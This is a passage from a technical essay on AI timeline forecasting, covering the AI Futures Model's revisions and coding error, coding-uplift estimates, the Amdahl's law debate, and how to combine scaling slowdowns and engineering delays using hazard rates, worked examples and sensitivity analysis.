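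In between, the multiplier rises as AI crosses the gaps listed earlier. Write $m_0$ for the multiplier at the start, $m_1$ for the multiplier at the superhuman coder and $x$ for the share of the total gap already crossed. They intended

$$m(x) = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_1 - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{x}.$$

Subtracting 1 isolates the part of the speed that comes from AI. With $m_0 = 1.1$ and $m_1 = 8.5$, this extra speed grows 75-fold over the whole gap and about 8.7-fold over the first half, so the multiplier at the halfway point is 1.87.

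The code left out the subtraction, so it calculated $1.1 \times (8.5/1.1)^{0.5}$ and got 3.06. A quarter of the way across, it gave 1.8 instead of 1.3. The two versions agree at both ends, which may be why the mistake was easy to miss, but the code overstated AI's contribution everywhere in between. In a correction added in December 2025, they said the error had moved the median by about nine months.

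The rule also had to allow for human research slowing from about 2028. The geometric mean described earlier reduces a pace of 3 to $\sqrt{1.5 \times 2.5}$, or about 1.9, though no data supported that choice of mean.

A more serious problem with the rule was that labour was the only input to algorithmic progress. A compute slowdown reduced the part of AI progress that comes from compute, but it didn't limit how many experiments the AI researchers could run. The model could therefore show AI making up for a compute shortage that should have limited the AI's own research.

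It also neglected diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms in the model would improve twice as fast forever. The extra speed should instead fade as new ideas become harder to find. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. The change moved his median 13 months later in the time-horizon version and eight months later in the version with gaps.

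### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced both versions in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with the automated coder. In the second, it acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself without needing human researchers. The same equations run throughout, in a loop:

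1. Effective compute sets the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of ability.
2. The laboratory divides the coding between people and AI agents. One task is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the total. Extra coders working in parallel also bring diminishing returns, and 100 times as much coding labour makes the coding only about ten times faster.
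3. Coding speed and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the laboratory completes, with a median $\rho$ of −0.155.
4. Multiplying the number of experiments by research taste gives research effort.
5. Research effort improves the software, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

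The laboratory divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders, so a compute slowdown affects the loop at all three points. Better research taste can offset some of the loss, because a laboratory that picks better experiments needs fewer of them. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. An AI at that level would speed up research a lot without using more chips for experiments.

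The assumed ceiling on research speed with unlimited coding labour is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times the normal pace. At the low end, AI coding can barely shorten a compute slowdown. At the high end, compute hardly limits the speedup from AI coding until very late.

With median parameters, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old time-horizon model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year shift to a smaller effect from AI assistance before the milestone, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because of the coding error. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and including experiment compute adds about another. Other parameter changes account for the rest. Most of the shift therefore comes from correcting the model, and much less from AI progress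 in 2025.

The model includes growth in compute, unlike Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which starts after AI has automated AI research and holds compute constant. But it has no separate component for engineering delay. For example, it assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, though Lifland thought collecting data might take longer in practice. He moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. The model can therefore be used to calculate how a compute slowdown changes the date, but the allowance for practical difficulties comes from Lifland's judgement.

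### What changed in 2026

The original version set the ability needed for an automated coder by extending METR's time horizon. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set it: the leading AI company's revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The project now gives coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what uplift an automated coder would produce than what time horizon it would need.

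A simplified calculation assumes that the part of the uplift that comes from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The AI part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The update also accounts for the time training takes. Researchers may discover a better method in a week, but the laboratory usually has to train a model with it before the AI improves. The earlier version applied software improvements immediately. The new version simulates the leading model's training runs, which makes progress after the automated coder arrives somewhat slower and a very fast acceleration less likely.

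The effect is similar to waiting for compute in the ten-month project. If finding an improvement takes three months and training a model with it takes another three, making the research ten times faster cuts the cycle from six months to 3.3. Any further speed-up in the research saves less than ten days. A compute slowdown that lengthened the training run would make this worse.

Another correction was to the model's starting point, which assumed that current progress was about as fast as it would be without AI help. This became less accurate as AI began to speed up research, and it made the model underestimate the effective compute behind recent gains in time horizon. The model then added AI's contribution to future growth, so its forecast date for the automated coder was too early. Any modeller who extends a recent trend and then adds an AI speed-up risks the same double counting, because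 the trend already includes part of the speed-up.

### The argument over Amdahl's law

Under *Amdahl's law*, from computer engineering, speeding up part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the AI 2027 scenario ignores this limit. AI 2027 forecasts that AI will make research 25 times faster once it reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher, and 2,000 times faster once it reaches superintelligence. A 2,000-fold speedup would require AI to speed up practically every part of the research process. Besides coding, researchers collect and clean data, design evaluations, supervise training runs and test for safety, and Newman expects some of this work to be much harder to automate.

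AI 2027 had answered a version of this objection. Even if half of researchers' time goes on carrying out experiments and AI doesn't speed that up, it argued, research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments. Newman replied that choosing experiments is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire well after it could carry them out. He also doubted that strength in one activity could make up for slowness in many others.

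AI 2027's large multipliers apply to milestones that AI reaches only when it can do the whole job. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher leaves no research tasks for people to do slowly. If data cleaning is hard to automate, AI reaches the milestone later, but the multiplier at that point need not be smaller. Newman accepted that his argument from Amdahl's law rested mostly on a misreading of the milestones.

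A commenter on the blog Interconnects makes the defenders' case that laboratories are plausibly a few years from fully automating research engineering. The commenter argues that even unassisted people might then need only about five more years to automate the rest of AI research, and that superhuman coders would shorten that time.

The definition doesn't help with forecasts of the superhuman coder itself, because until it arrives people still do some of the coding. If AI does a share $f$ of the work instantly, labour becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as productive, which is 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Kwa's METR note uses this formula in its model, which never reaches full automation. But he gives labour only 12% to 35% of the weight in research, so if the weights sum to one, 99% automation makes research only about 1.7 to 5 times faster.

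Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of AI improvement. An AI may become cheaper to run, so a laboratory gets more research from each chip, or more capable, so fewer tasks need people. When the tasks that still need people limit progress, running more copies of the same AI adds little. A modeller should therefore not treat a fall in AI prices as automating more of the work.

Even if AI automated all the research tasks, some engineering delay would remain. One of AI 2027's authors told Newman that the multiplier covers what researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities, and that data collection should probably be treated separately. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, limits on how much they can do in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration.

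### How much faster research has become

Greater use of AI may not make research much faster. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI was writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, though most of it was of low value. AI may write scripts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises its share of the code without saving anyone much time.

Direct estimates of coding uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a geometric mean uplift of 4. Greenblatt privately put the effect on all AI research labour at 1.7. Staff surveys probably overstate the uplift, since an earlier METR study found that developers overestimated how much AI was helping them.

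METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as in earlier years covers overall progress, so it should be lower than an estimate for coding alone. In the ten-month project, making the engineering four times faster makes the whole project 2.1 times faster. That happens to fit both Anthropic figures, but the match is weak evidence that compute explains the difference between them, because the 70% share of engineering is invented and the survey covers only coding.

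The 2026 update to the AI Futures Model reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. If this holds up, AI may learn to choose experiments sooner than Newman expected. But the test leaves out choices that nobody can check quickly, which are often the hardest in research.

The growth of uplift may be easier to estimate than its level, because if staff always overstate the part due to AI by the same factor, their estimates still give the correct doubling time. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part due to AI, which is the amount above 1, therefore grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project adjusts this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually far ahead of the company's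 trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

The current level of uplift still affects the forecast date. With a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, an automated coder is 13 months away if uplift is now 4, 21 months away if it is 2, and 33 months away if it is 1.2.

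## Combining the two slowdowns: separate components or one hazard rate

After estimating the engineering delay and the scaling slowdown, a modeller has to combine them into a single distribution of arrival dates. One way is to keep them as separate components and simulate them together. Another is to choose one yearly chance of arrival that allows for both.

### Two kinds of hazard rate

Forecasters use "hazard rate" to mean two different things. The *arrival hazard* is the chance per year that the milestone arrives, given that it hasn't already, and the *onset hazard* is the chance per year that progress slows, given that it hasn't already. The onset hazard is only an input to the arrival hazard, which is the forecast itself.

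Suppose the arrival hazard is 0.15 a year at the current pace of progress and 0.075 at half that pace, and the onset hazard is 0.25 a year. The arrival hazard starts at 0.15, falls to about 0.10 after four years as the slowdown becomes more likely to have begun, and eventually approaches 0.075. Subtracting the onset hazard from the arrival hazard would make no sense, because the onset hazard determines how soon the slowdown is likely to begin, not how much it lowers the arrival hazard. With the slowdown included, the median wait rises from 4.6 years to 6.3.

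Every smooth distribution of arrival dates has exactly one hazard rate, which may change over time, so a single hazard curve can give the same forecast as a simulation with twenty components. But different simulations can produce the same curve, so the curve does not show why the milestone is late.

### How each slowdown changes the arrival hazard

Let $M(t)$ be the progress made by time $t$, in units of one year's progress at today's pace, and let $v(t)$ be the current pace, which is 1 today. Suppose that success depends on how much progress people have made and not on how much time has passed. Each small step of progress $dM$ then brings a chance $\lambda\,dM$ of reaching the milestone. In a short time $dt$ the field makes $v\,dt$ of progress, so the chance of success in that time is $\lambda v\,dt$, and the arrival hazard is

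$$h(t) = \lambda\big(M(t)\big)\,v(t).$$

The arrival hazard is the chance per unit of progress multiplied by the current pace. Each kind of slowdown enters this formula in its own place:

- A scaling slowdown reduces $v$. If the pace halves, the same unit of progress takes twice as long, so its chance of success is spread over twice the time.
- A progress gap of $G$ units replaces $\lambda(M)$ with $\lambda(M - G)$, which is zero until the field has closed the gap.
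- A calendar delay of $d$ years replaces $h(t)$ with $h(t - d)$, so that everything happens $d$ years later.

AI that helps with research raises $v$, so it partly offsets a scaling slowdown and shortens the time needed to close a progress gap.

The chance per unit, $\lambda$, can vary, and in a forecast that extends METR's time horizons it rises steeply near the target. A slowdown then lowers the arrival hazard in two ways, because the field moves more slowly and is further from the target than it would have been. For example, suppose $\lambda$ rises in proportion to progress, and the pace falls from one unit a year to half a unit after year 4. By year 8 the field has made six units of progress instead of eight, so $\lambda$ is 75% of what it would have been. Combined with the halved pace, this reduces the arrival hazard to 37.5% of what it would have been.

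### A worked example

A constant $\lambda$ makes the arithmetic easy to check by hand. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.15 per unit of progress, and the field makes one unit of progress a year until the scaling slowdown halves that pace after year 4. The engineering delay is a progress gap of two units.

Reaching the median takes $\ln 2 / 0.15 = 4.62$ units of progress, plus the two units of the gap if there is one.

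| What the forecast includes | Median wait | Chance by year 2 | Chance by year 4 | Chance by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slowdown | 4.62 years | 26% | 45% | 78% |
| Scaling slowdown | 5.24 years | 26% | 45% | 65% |
| Progress gap | 6.62 years | 0% | 26% | 70% |
| Both | 9.24 years | 0% | 26% | 53% |
| Scaling slowdown and a two-year calendar delay | 7.24 years | 0% | 26% | 59% |

When both slowdowns are present, even odds require 6.62 units. The field makes four of them in the first four years. The other 2.62 come at half that rate and take 5.24 years, for a total of 9.24 years.

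On its own, the scaling slowdown adds 0.62 years to the median and the gap adds two. Together they add 4.62 years, which is two years more than the sum. Those two extra years are the *interaction*. The gap pushes two more units of work past year 4, where each unit takes an extra year. The calendar delay in the last row has no interaction with the slowdown and adds exactly two years. (To say how much of the combined delay each slowdown causes, a modeller first has to decide how to divide the interaction between them.)

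How the two slowdowns interact depends on when scaling slows. If scaling slowed after year 7 instead, the median with the gap would stay at 6.62 years, and the slowdown would affect only the later half of the distribution.

The modeller also has to decide when a calendar delay occurs. In the table, it comes at the end, like a fixed period of testing before release. If the two years came at the start, with scaling continuing but no chance of success, they would use up two of the four fast years, and the median would be 9.24 years, the same as with the progress gap.

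### One rate with the same median

A constant hazard of 0.075 a year also gives a median of 9.24 years. The full model's arrival hazard is zero for two years, 0.15 a year for the next two and 0.075 after that. Its average over the first four years is therefore 0.075, so both models give the same probability of arrival by any date from year 4 on.

The constant rate and the full model differ only in the early years. The constant rate gives a 14% chance of arrival by year 2 and 20% by year 3, while the full model gives 0% and 14%. This hardly matters for someone planning ten years ahead, but a company or government using the constant rate to decide what to do next year would be preparing for an arrival that the full model rules out.

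Letting the rate change over time removes this error, but the forecaster still can't tell how to revise the forecast when something changes. Suppose investors commit enough money for one more year of fast scaling. In the full model, the slowdown moves to year 5 and the median falls to 8.24 years. A forecaster who has only the rate of 0.075 knows that the rate should rise, but not by how much.

Even the exact arrival curve does not determine whether the engineering work is a progress gap or a calendar delay. A two-year calendar delay at the end, combined with a scaling slowdown that starts after year 2, produces the same arrival hazard as the full model: zero for two years, 0.15 for the next two and 0.075 after that. But if a new tool halves the engineering work, the median falls by two years, to 7.24, under a two-unit progress gap and by only one year, to 8.24, under a two-year calendar delay.

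### Uncertainty about the rate

So far we have assumed that the chance of arrival per unit of progress is known. In practice, a forecaster might not know whether progress is fairly close to the milestone or far from it. They might, for example, give equal weight to a fast world, with an arrival hazard of 0.20 a year, and a slow world, with 0.05.

| Years without arrival | Weight on the fast world | Combined arrival hazard |
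|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% a year |
| 5 | 32% | 9.8% a year |
| 10 | 18% | 7.7% a year |
| 20 | 5% | 5.7% a year |

The combined hazard falls even though the hazard in each world is constant. Each year without arrival is evidence for the slow world, so the forecaster gives that world more weight. A forecaster who kept the weights at 50% and used 12.5% a year throughout would get a 71% chance of arrival within ten years, instead of the correct 63%.

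Erdil's forecast in the dialogue that Habryka moderated has this shape. He gave a median of 40 years, a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 75 and a one-in-five chance of waiting more than 175. Those figures imply an average arrival hazard of about 1.7% a year until the median, 1.2% from then until year 75 and 0.5% over the following century. Part of the decline may reflect slower scaling, which he expected within five to ten years. But part of it reflects his doubts about the compute-based models, and each decade without the milestone would strengthen those doubts.

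The arrival hazard can therefore fall because progress has slowed or because the milestone was further away than it looked. A forecaster who infers the size of the scaling slowdown from a falling hazard curve will overestimate it if some of the fall comes from uncertainty about the distance to the milestone.

### The case for one rate

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy contains the most developed argument for a single rate. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. This person learns only how much time, labour and computing the field has used, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He asks what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036.

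Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* describes the basic model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/w}.$$

The first trial succeeds with probability $1/N$, and $w$ controls how quickly failures reduce that probability. Davidson's central choice is $N = 300$ and $w = 1$. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of success within the 16 years to 2036 is about 4%. Because the true chance of success per year is unknown, the model is another mixture of fast and slow worlds, with a continuous range of them instead of two.

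The oldest rule of this kind, Laplace's rule of succession, sets $N$ at 2. It gives 20% by 2036, but it also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson therefore chose $N$ by looking at how long other ambitious research took. He listed 11 examples of successful research and development, with a median completion time of 75 years. The strongest reason for using one rate is that these times include every kind of delay, even from causes that a modeller listing separate components might miss.

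The single rate can also allow for a scaling slowdown. In another version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a system, so the number of trials per year plays the part of the pace $v$. If spending on the largest training run reached only $100 million by 2036, there would be about 770 more trials after 2020, and the chance of AGI by then would be 7%. If spending reached $100 billion, there would be about 1,470 trials and a 13% chance. (Laboratories' compute budgets have grown so much since then that the lower assumption now looks far too cautious.)

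Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each trial would take longer than the last, because 1% of a growing total is a growing amount of work. With central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are counted in calendar years, 8% if they are counted in researchers' work and 15% if they are counted in compute. Because the estimate depends on this choice, using a single hazard rate still requires a theory of what drives progress, though a much simpler one than modelling separate components does.

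Davidson was unsure which of several such rules to use, so he averaged them and then changed their weights to reflect the years of failure. He illustrates the need for this with a button that is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind makes a sound on 80% of presses and the other on 1%. The first press has a 40.5% chance of making a sound. If it is silent, the button is probably the second kind, and the chance for the next press drops to about 14%. For his final estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, Davidson also started with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible.

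Open Philanthropy's report acknowledges that this approach ignores what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. It therefore overestimates the chance of reaching the milestone in the next few years when systems are clearly far from it, and underestimates that chance when they are close. Assuming that AGI does not arrive by 2025 lowers the estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The omission is a more serious problem in 2026 than it was in 2021, because METR's time horizons and the laboratories' own research data now provide a direct, though disputed, measure of progress.

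A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's summary, had a more basic objection. The commenter did not think AI research had a clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the result useless. Davidson can answer part of this. He sets the first trial's probability to match the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, so the result barely changes if a trial is a month instead of a year. But he still has to guess the chance for the longer period. He considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable for the first year, and that range alone changes the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 9%.

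### The case for separate components

Separate components let a forecaster use different evidence for different parts of the delay. Company accounts and power contracts provide some evidence about when scaling will slow, but almost none about how long it takes to make an AI work in a large codebase. With a single rate, the forecaster has to combine both kinds of evidence into one number.

Separate components also let forecasters answer conditional questions. Sarma and colleagues found that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend asking how the expected dates change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. In the worked example, a policy that prevented the scaling slowdown would bring the median forward from 9.24 years to 6.62. Forecasters couldn't calculate this change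 from the constant rate of 0.075.

Even a rough split into two periods can improve on a constant rate. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three to four years. She gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs by then. After that, she expected progress to continue more slowly because further scaling would be much more expensive.

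Her median was 13 years. Taking the first period as three and a half years, the 25% implies an arrival hazard of about 8.2% a year. To reach even odds by year 13, the hazard then has to average about 4.3%. So the rate roughly halves when cheap scaling ends, though the exact ratio depends on whether that takes three years or four. A constant rate with the same median would give only a 17% chance in the first period. (Cotra has since shortened her forecast considerably, so these figures illustrate the method and not her current view.)

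Kokotajlo thought that the milestone would more likely than not arrive before cheap scaling ended. Habryka pointed out that such a boundary exaggerates disagreements. A forecaster who thinks the remaining cheap scaling is enough will expect the milestone soon, while one who thinks it falls slightly short will expect a much longer wait, with little probability on the dates in between. Cotra's dates were therefore sensitive to small changes in the amount of compute she thought necessary. In the worked example, the two-unit gap likewise lowers the chance of arrival before the slowdown from 45% to 26%. A single hazard rate hides this sensitivity because it has no boundary.

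The main argument against separate components is that they require more estimates. The constant hazard rate needs one number, while the worked example needs four, and a realistic model needs a range for each, usually with little data behind it. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts against which to check any method, so nobody can yet show that detailed models predict dates better than simple ones. A detailed model can also look more reliable than it is, because readers may mistake more inputs for more evidence.

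### When the slowdowns share a cause

A modeller who uses components also has to decide how they depend on one another. Treating them as independent is easiest, but it can greatly change the forecast. Open Philanthropy's report gives an extreme example. Suppose AGI requires several separate achievements, and Laplace's rule sets the chance of each after 64 years of failure. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is still missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are.

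These low figures depend on the assumption that success in one area is not evidence about the others. If researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 achievements, the last three would be just as hard in the model as if they had completed none. Most people would conclude that the last three were probably within reach too.

The engineering delay and the scaling slowdown are probably related as well, for several reasons.

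The most direct link between engineering delays and scaling slowdowns is money. If the engineering takes longer than expected, products arrive late and earn less, so investors may stop paying for larger training runs.

The slowdowns can also have the same technical cause. If laboratories run short of good training data, each increase in compute brings less progress, and engineers spend longer making data. A modeller who includes the shortage in both components should make them worsen together and check that neither already contains the other's share of the delay. The slowdowns are also linked in Erdil's median scenario, where software progress slows along with compute growth and most of the remaining work is gradual engineering to remove the systems' faults. That engineering then falls mainly in the slow period, where the interaction is largest.

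But a pause in scaling might give engineers time to catch up. Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that if AI progress stopped, people would still make existing models far more valuable by 2030 by building better products with them. Cotra doubted that the value would grow a hundredfold, and Kokotajlo conceded that a hundredfold was closer to an upper limit. If some engineering work continues at its usual speed when scaling slows, the time it takes is a calendar delay. In the worked example, splitting the two-unit gap into one unit of progress and one year of calendar delay lowers the median from 9.24 years to 8.24.

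To see how much the relation between the slowdowns matters, suppose the gap is equally likely to be zero or four units, so its average is still two, and the scaling slowdown after year 4 has a 50% chance of happening.

| How the slowdowns are related | Median wait | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen or neither does | 8.4 years | 12.0 years | 18% |
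| Independent | 8.0 years | 11.2 years | 15% |
| Exactly one happens | 7.6 years | 10.5 years | 13% |

The relation between the two slowdowns moves the median by less than a year but affects long waits more. It changes the average wait only because the engineering delay is modelled as a progress gap, which interacts with the scaling slowdown. If the delay were instead zero or four calendar years, the average would be the same in all three rows.

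Choosing a correlation directly is hard, because nobody has a record of many past slowdowns from which to measure it. It is usually easier to model the shared cause. The simulation can draw the state of AI companies' revenue first, for example, and then make both a long engineering delay and an early end to spending growth more likely in runs where revenue disappoints. The full calculation then has four steps:

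1. Draw the shared causes, and then a chance per unit of progress, a progress gap, a calendar delay and a starting date and depth for the scaling slowdown that fit them.
2. Calculate how much progress the field has made by each date, and from that the chance of still waiting.
3. Average the chance of still waiting across all the runs, date by date.
4. Convert the average into an arrival hazard, if anyone needs a single rate.

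The order of the last two steps matters because averaging the runs' hazards with fixed weights repeats the mistake of keeping the fast and slow worlds at 50% each, which puts the forecast milestone too early.

### Which to use

The two slowdowns should be separate components if some evidence or decision would change the forecast for one but not the other. If nobody can name any such evidence or decision, splitting them adds parameters without adding information, and a single hazard rate is better.

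In Open Philanthropy's report, Davidson similarly considers his method less useful when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are progressing, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters can estimate separate components for the superhuman coder because they have time horizons, compute data and lists of remaining gaps. They have much less evidence for a milestone such as AI that can do every remote job, so a single rate based on the history of comparable projects may work just as well.

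Even when the evidence is good, a milestone's likely timing can determine the choice. The modeller can leave the slowdown out if nearly all of the milestone's probability falls before scaling could slow. If much of it falls afterwards, a progress gap and a slowdown lengthen each other, and the modeller should include both, along with any causes they share.

Most forecasts need both separate components for the delays that people understand and a simple allowance for causes that nobody has listed. In the worked example, assigning a 10% probability to the milestone never arriving raises the median from 9.24 years to 10.8. Because that 10% is a guess and has a large effect, the modeller should report the median with and without it.

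## Measuring how much each slowdown moves the forecast

A model that contains both slowdowns gives one distribution of dates, which doesn't show how much of the delay comes from each. The modeller can measure this by running the model with neither slowdown, with each one alone and with both. To switch a slowdown off, the modeller has to decide what replaces it. For a scaling slowdown, the replacement is usually compute growing at its present rate throughout the simulation. For an engineering delay, it is the amount of engineering time already contained in the trend.

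The modeller should record more than the median from each run. The table gives the years by which the worked example reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival.

| What the forecast includes | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slowdown | 0.70 | 4.62 | 15.35 |
| Scaling slowdown | 0.70 | 5.24 | 26.70 |
| Progress gap | 2.70 | 6.62 | 17.35 |
| Both | 2.70 | 9.24 | 30.70 |

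The gap alone adds two years in every column. The scaling slowdown alone adds nothing to the 10% date, 0.62 years to the median and 11.35 years to the 90% date. The slowdown only stretches the time after year 4. By then, the field has almost finished in the median case, but in the 90% case it still has more than 11 units of progress to make. The gap therefore moves the median about three times as much as the slowdown does, but the slowdown has a far larger effect on the chance of a very long wait.

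### Dividing up the interaction

At the median, the two slowdowns together add 4.62 years, of which 2.00 come from their interaction. How much of that total is due to the scaling slowdown depends on which slowdown the modeller adds first.

| Order | Scaling slowdown adds | Progress gap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown first | 0.62 | 4.00 |
| Gap first | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| **Average** | **1.62** | **3.00** |

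Averaging over the orders gives each slowdown half of the interaction. This average is called the *Shapley value*, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for dividing the gains from cooperation. At the 90% date it assigns 12.35 years to the slowdown and 3.00 to the gap. The method works for more than two components, but each added component doubles the number of runs, from four for two components to 32 for five.

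The average divides the delay fairly between the slowdowns, but it doesn't predict how far the forecast would move if one of them were removed. Preventing the scaling slowdown would bring the full forecast forward by 2.62 years, and closing the gap would bring it forward by 4.00 years. These reductions add up to more than the whole delay because removing either slowdown also removes the interaction between them. For a decision about one slowdown, the right number is the reduction from removing it.

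### Varying the inputs

The four runs use one value for each input. The next step is to vary each input across its plausible range while holding the others at their central values. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Input | Central value | Range | Median wait | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival per unit of progress | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.10 | 6.9 to 13.9 | 23.0 to 46.1 |
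| Size of the gap | 2 units | 0 to 4 units | 5.2 to 13.2 | 26.7 to 34.7 |
| Start of the slowdown | Year 4 | Year 8 to year 2 | 6.6 to 11.2 | 26.7 to 32.7 |
| Pace after the slowdown | One half | Three-quarters to one third | 7.5 to 11.9 | 21.8 to 44.1 |

The size of the gap moves the median most, by eight years. With a range of one to three units, however, it would have moved the median by only four years, less than any other input. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen ranges as much as on the model, and a modeller who is overconfident about an input will give it too narrow a range and underestimate its effect.

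Changing one input at a time also misses interactions. If the slowdown starts in year 8, for example, its depth has no effect on the median, because the median arrival comes before the slowdown. Some inputs should also change together. If a forecaster learns that investors are losing patience, both the start and the depth of the slowdown should probably change.

### Variance-based sensitivity analysis

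*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together and asks how much less uncertain the result would be if the modeller knew one of them. Write $Y$ for the result and $X$ for an input. The share of the uncertainty that $X$ explains on its own is

$$S_X = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\text{E}[Y \mid X]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the average result varies across the possible values of $X$, with each average taken over everything else. If the average barely varies, knowing $X$ would do little to help predict the result.

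Suppose a forecaster gives the gap and the slowdown in the worked example independent 50% chances of happening. The four cases are then equally likely, and the median wait is 4.62 years with neither, 5.24 with only the slowdown, 6.62 with only the gap and 9.24 with both. The median averages 4.93 years without the gap and 7.93 with it. The gap explains 71% of the variance in the median, the slowdown explains 21%, and their interaction explains the remaining 8%. For the 90% date, the slowdown explains 94% of the variance and the gap about 6%.

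The method adds little for two slowdowns, since the four runs already show the effect of each one alone and of both together. The method becomes useful when a model has dozens of uncertain inputs that affect one another and each run takes a fraction of a second. A common design needs $N(d+2)$ runs for $d$ inputs, where $N$ is the number of random samples. With 5,000 samples, a model with 33 inputs needs 175,000 runs.

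Dividing the forecast's variance into a share for each input assumes that the inputs are independent, and in timeline models they often aren't. A few runs with very long waits can also dominate the variance, and a run in which the milestone never arrives makes it infinite. Using the chance of arrival by a chosen year as the result avoids this. The most common misreading is to treat an input's share of the variance as the size of the delay it causes. If everybody knew for certain that the rate of scaling would halve after year 4, the slowdown would explain none of the variance but would still add years to the forecast.

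Thomas Kwa's METR note on a simpler timelines model uses a less demanding version of the same idea. For each of the model's eight parameters, Kwa fixed a value, let the others vary and recorded the median date at which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. Two parameters mattered most: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate a larger share of the work. But a high value for the first alone gives a median of only 2034. The second pushes the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The relative weight of labour and compute made little difference because both grow fast in Kwa's model. The ranking doesn't include a compute slowdown because every run uses the same path for compute.

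### The AI 2027 revisions of May 2025

The AI 2027 forecast comes with a published table that measures something slightly different, the effect of each model revision. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in Lifland and Jurkovic and estimated how far each revision moved his median date for the superhuman coder. The figures are in months, and a plus sign means later.

| Revision | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
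|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Accelerating growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
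| **Sum of the rows** | **+21** | **+13** |
| **Actual change in the median** | **+18** | **+15** |

The rows don't add up to the actual change. Lifland attributes this to noise, since each figure comes from 5,000 simulations and is accurate only to within a month or two. Interactions between the revisions may also explain some of the gap. A modeller can reduce the noise by using the same random draws before and after each revision, so that most of the random variation cancels out.

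The compute row shows no change in one model and a two-month change in the other, but these figures don't measure the full effect of a compute slowdown. The benchmarks-and-gaps model already had compute growth halving from 2029, and the revision replaced one schedule with another. Measuring the slowdown itself would take a run in which compute growth never slows. In the worked example, removing the slowdown changes the median by 2.62 years, while delaying its start from year 4 to year 5 changes it by only one year.

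The time-horizon model's original median, August 2027, can also explain the zeros in its column. If the old and new schedules differ mainly from 2028 onwards, switching between them can't move an earlier median, however much it delays the later half of the distribution.

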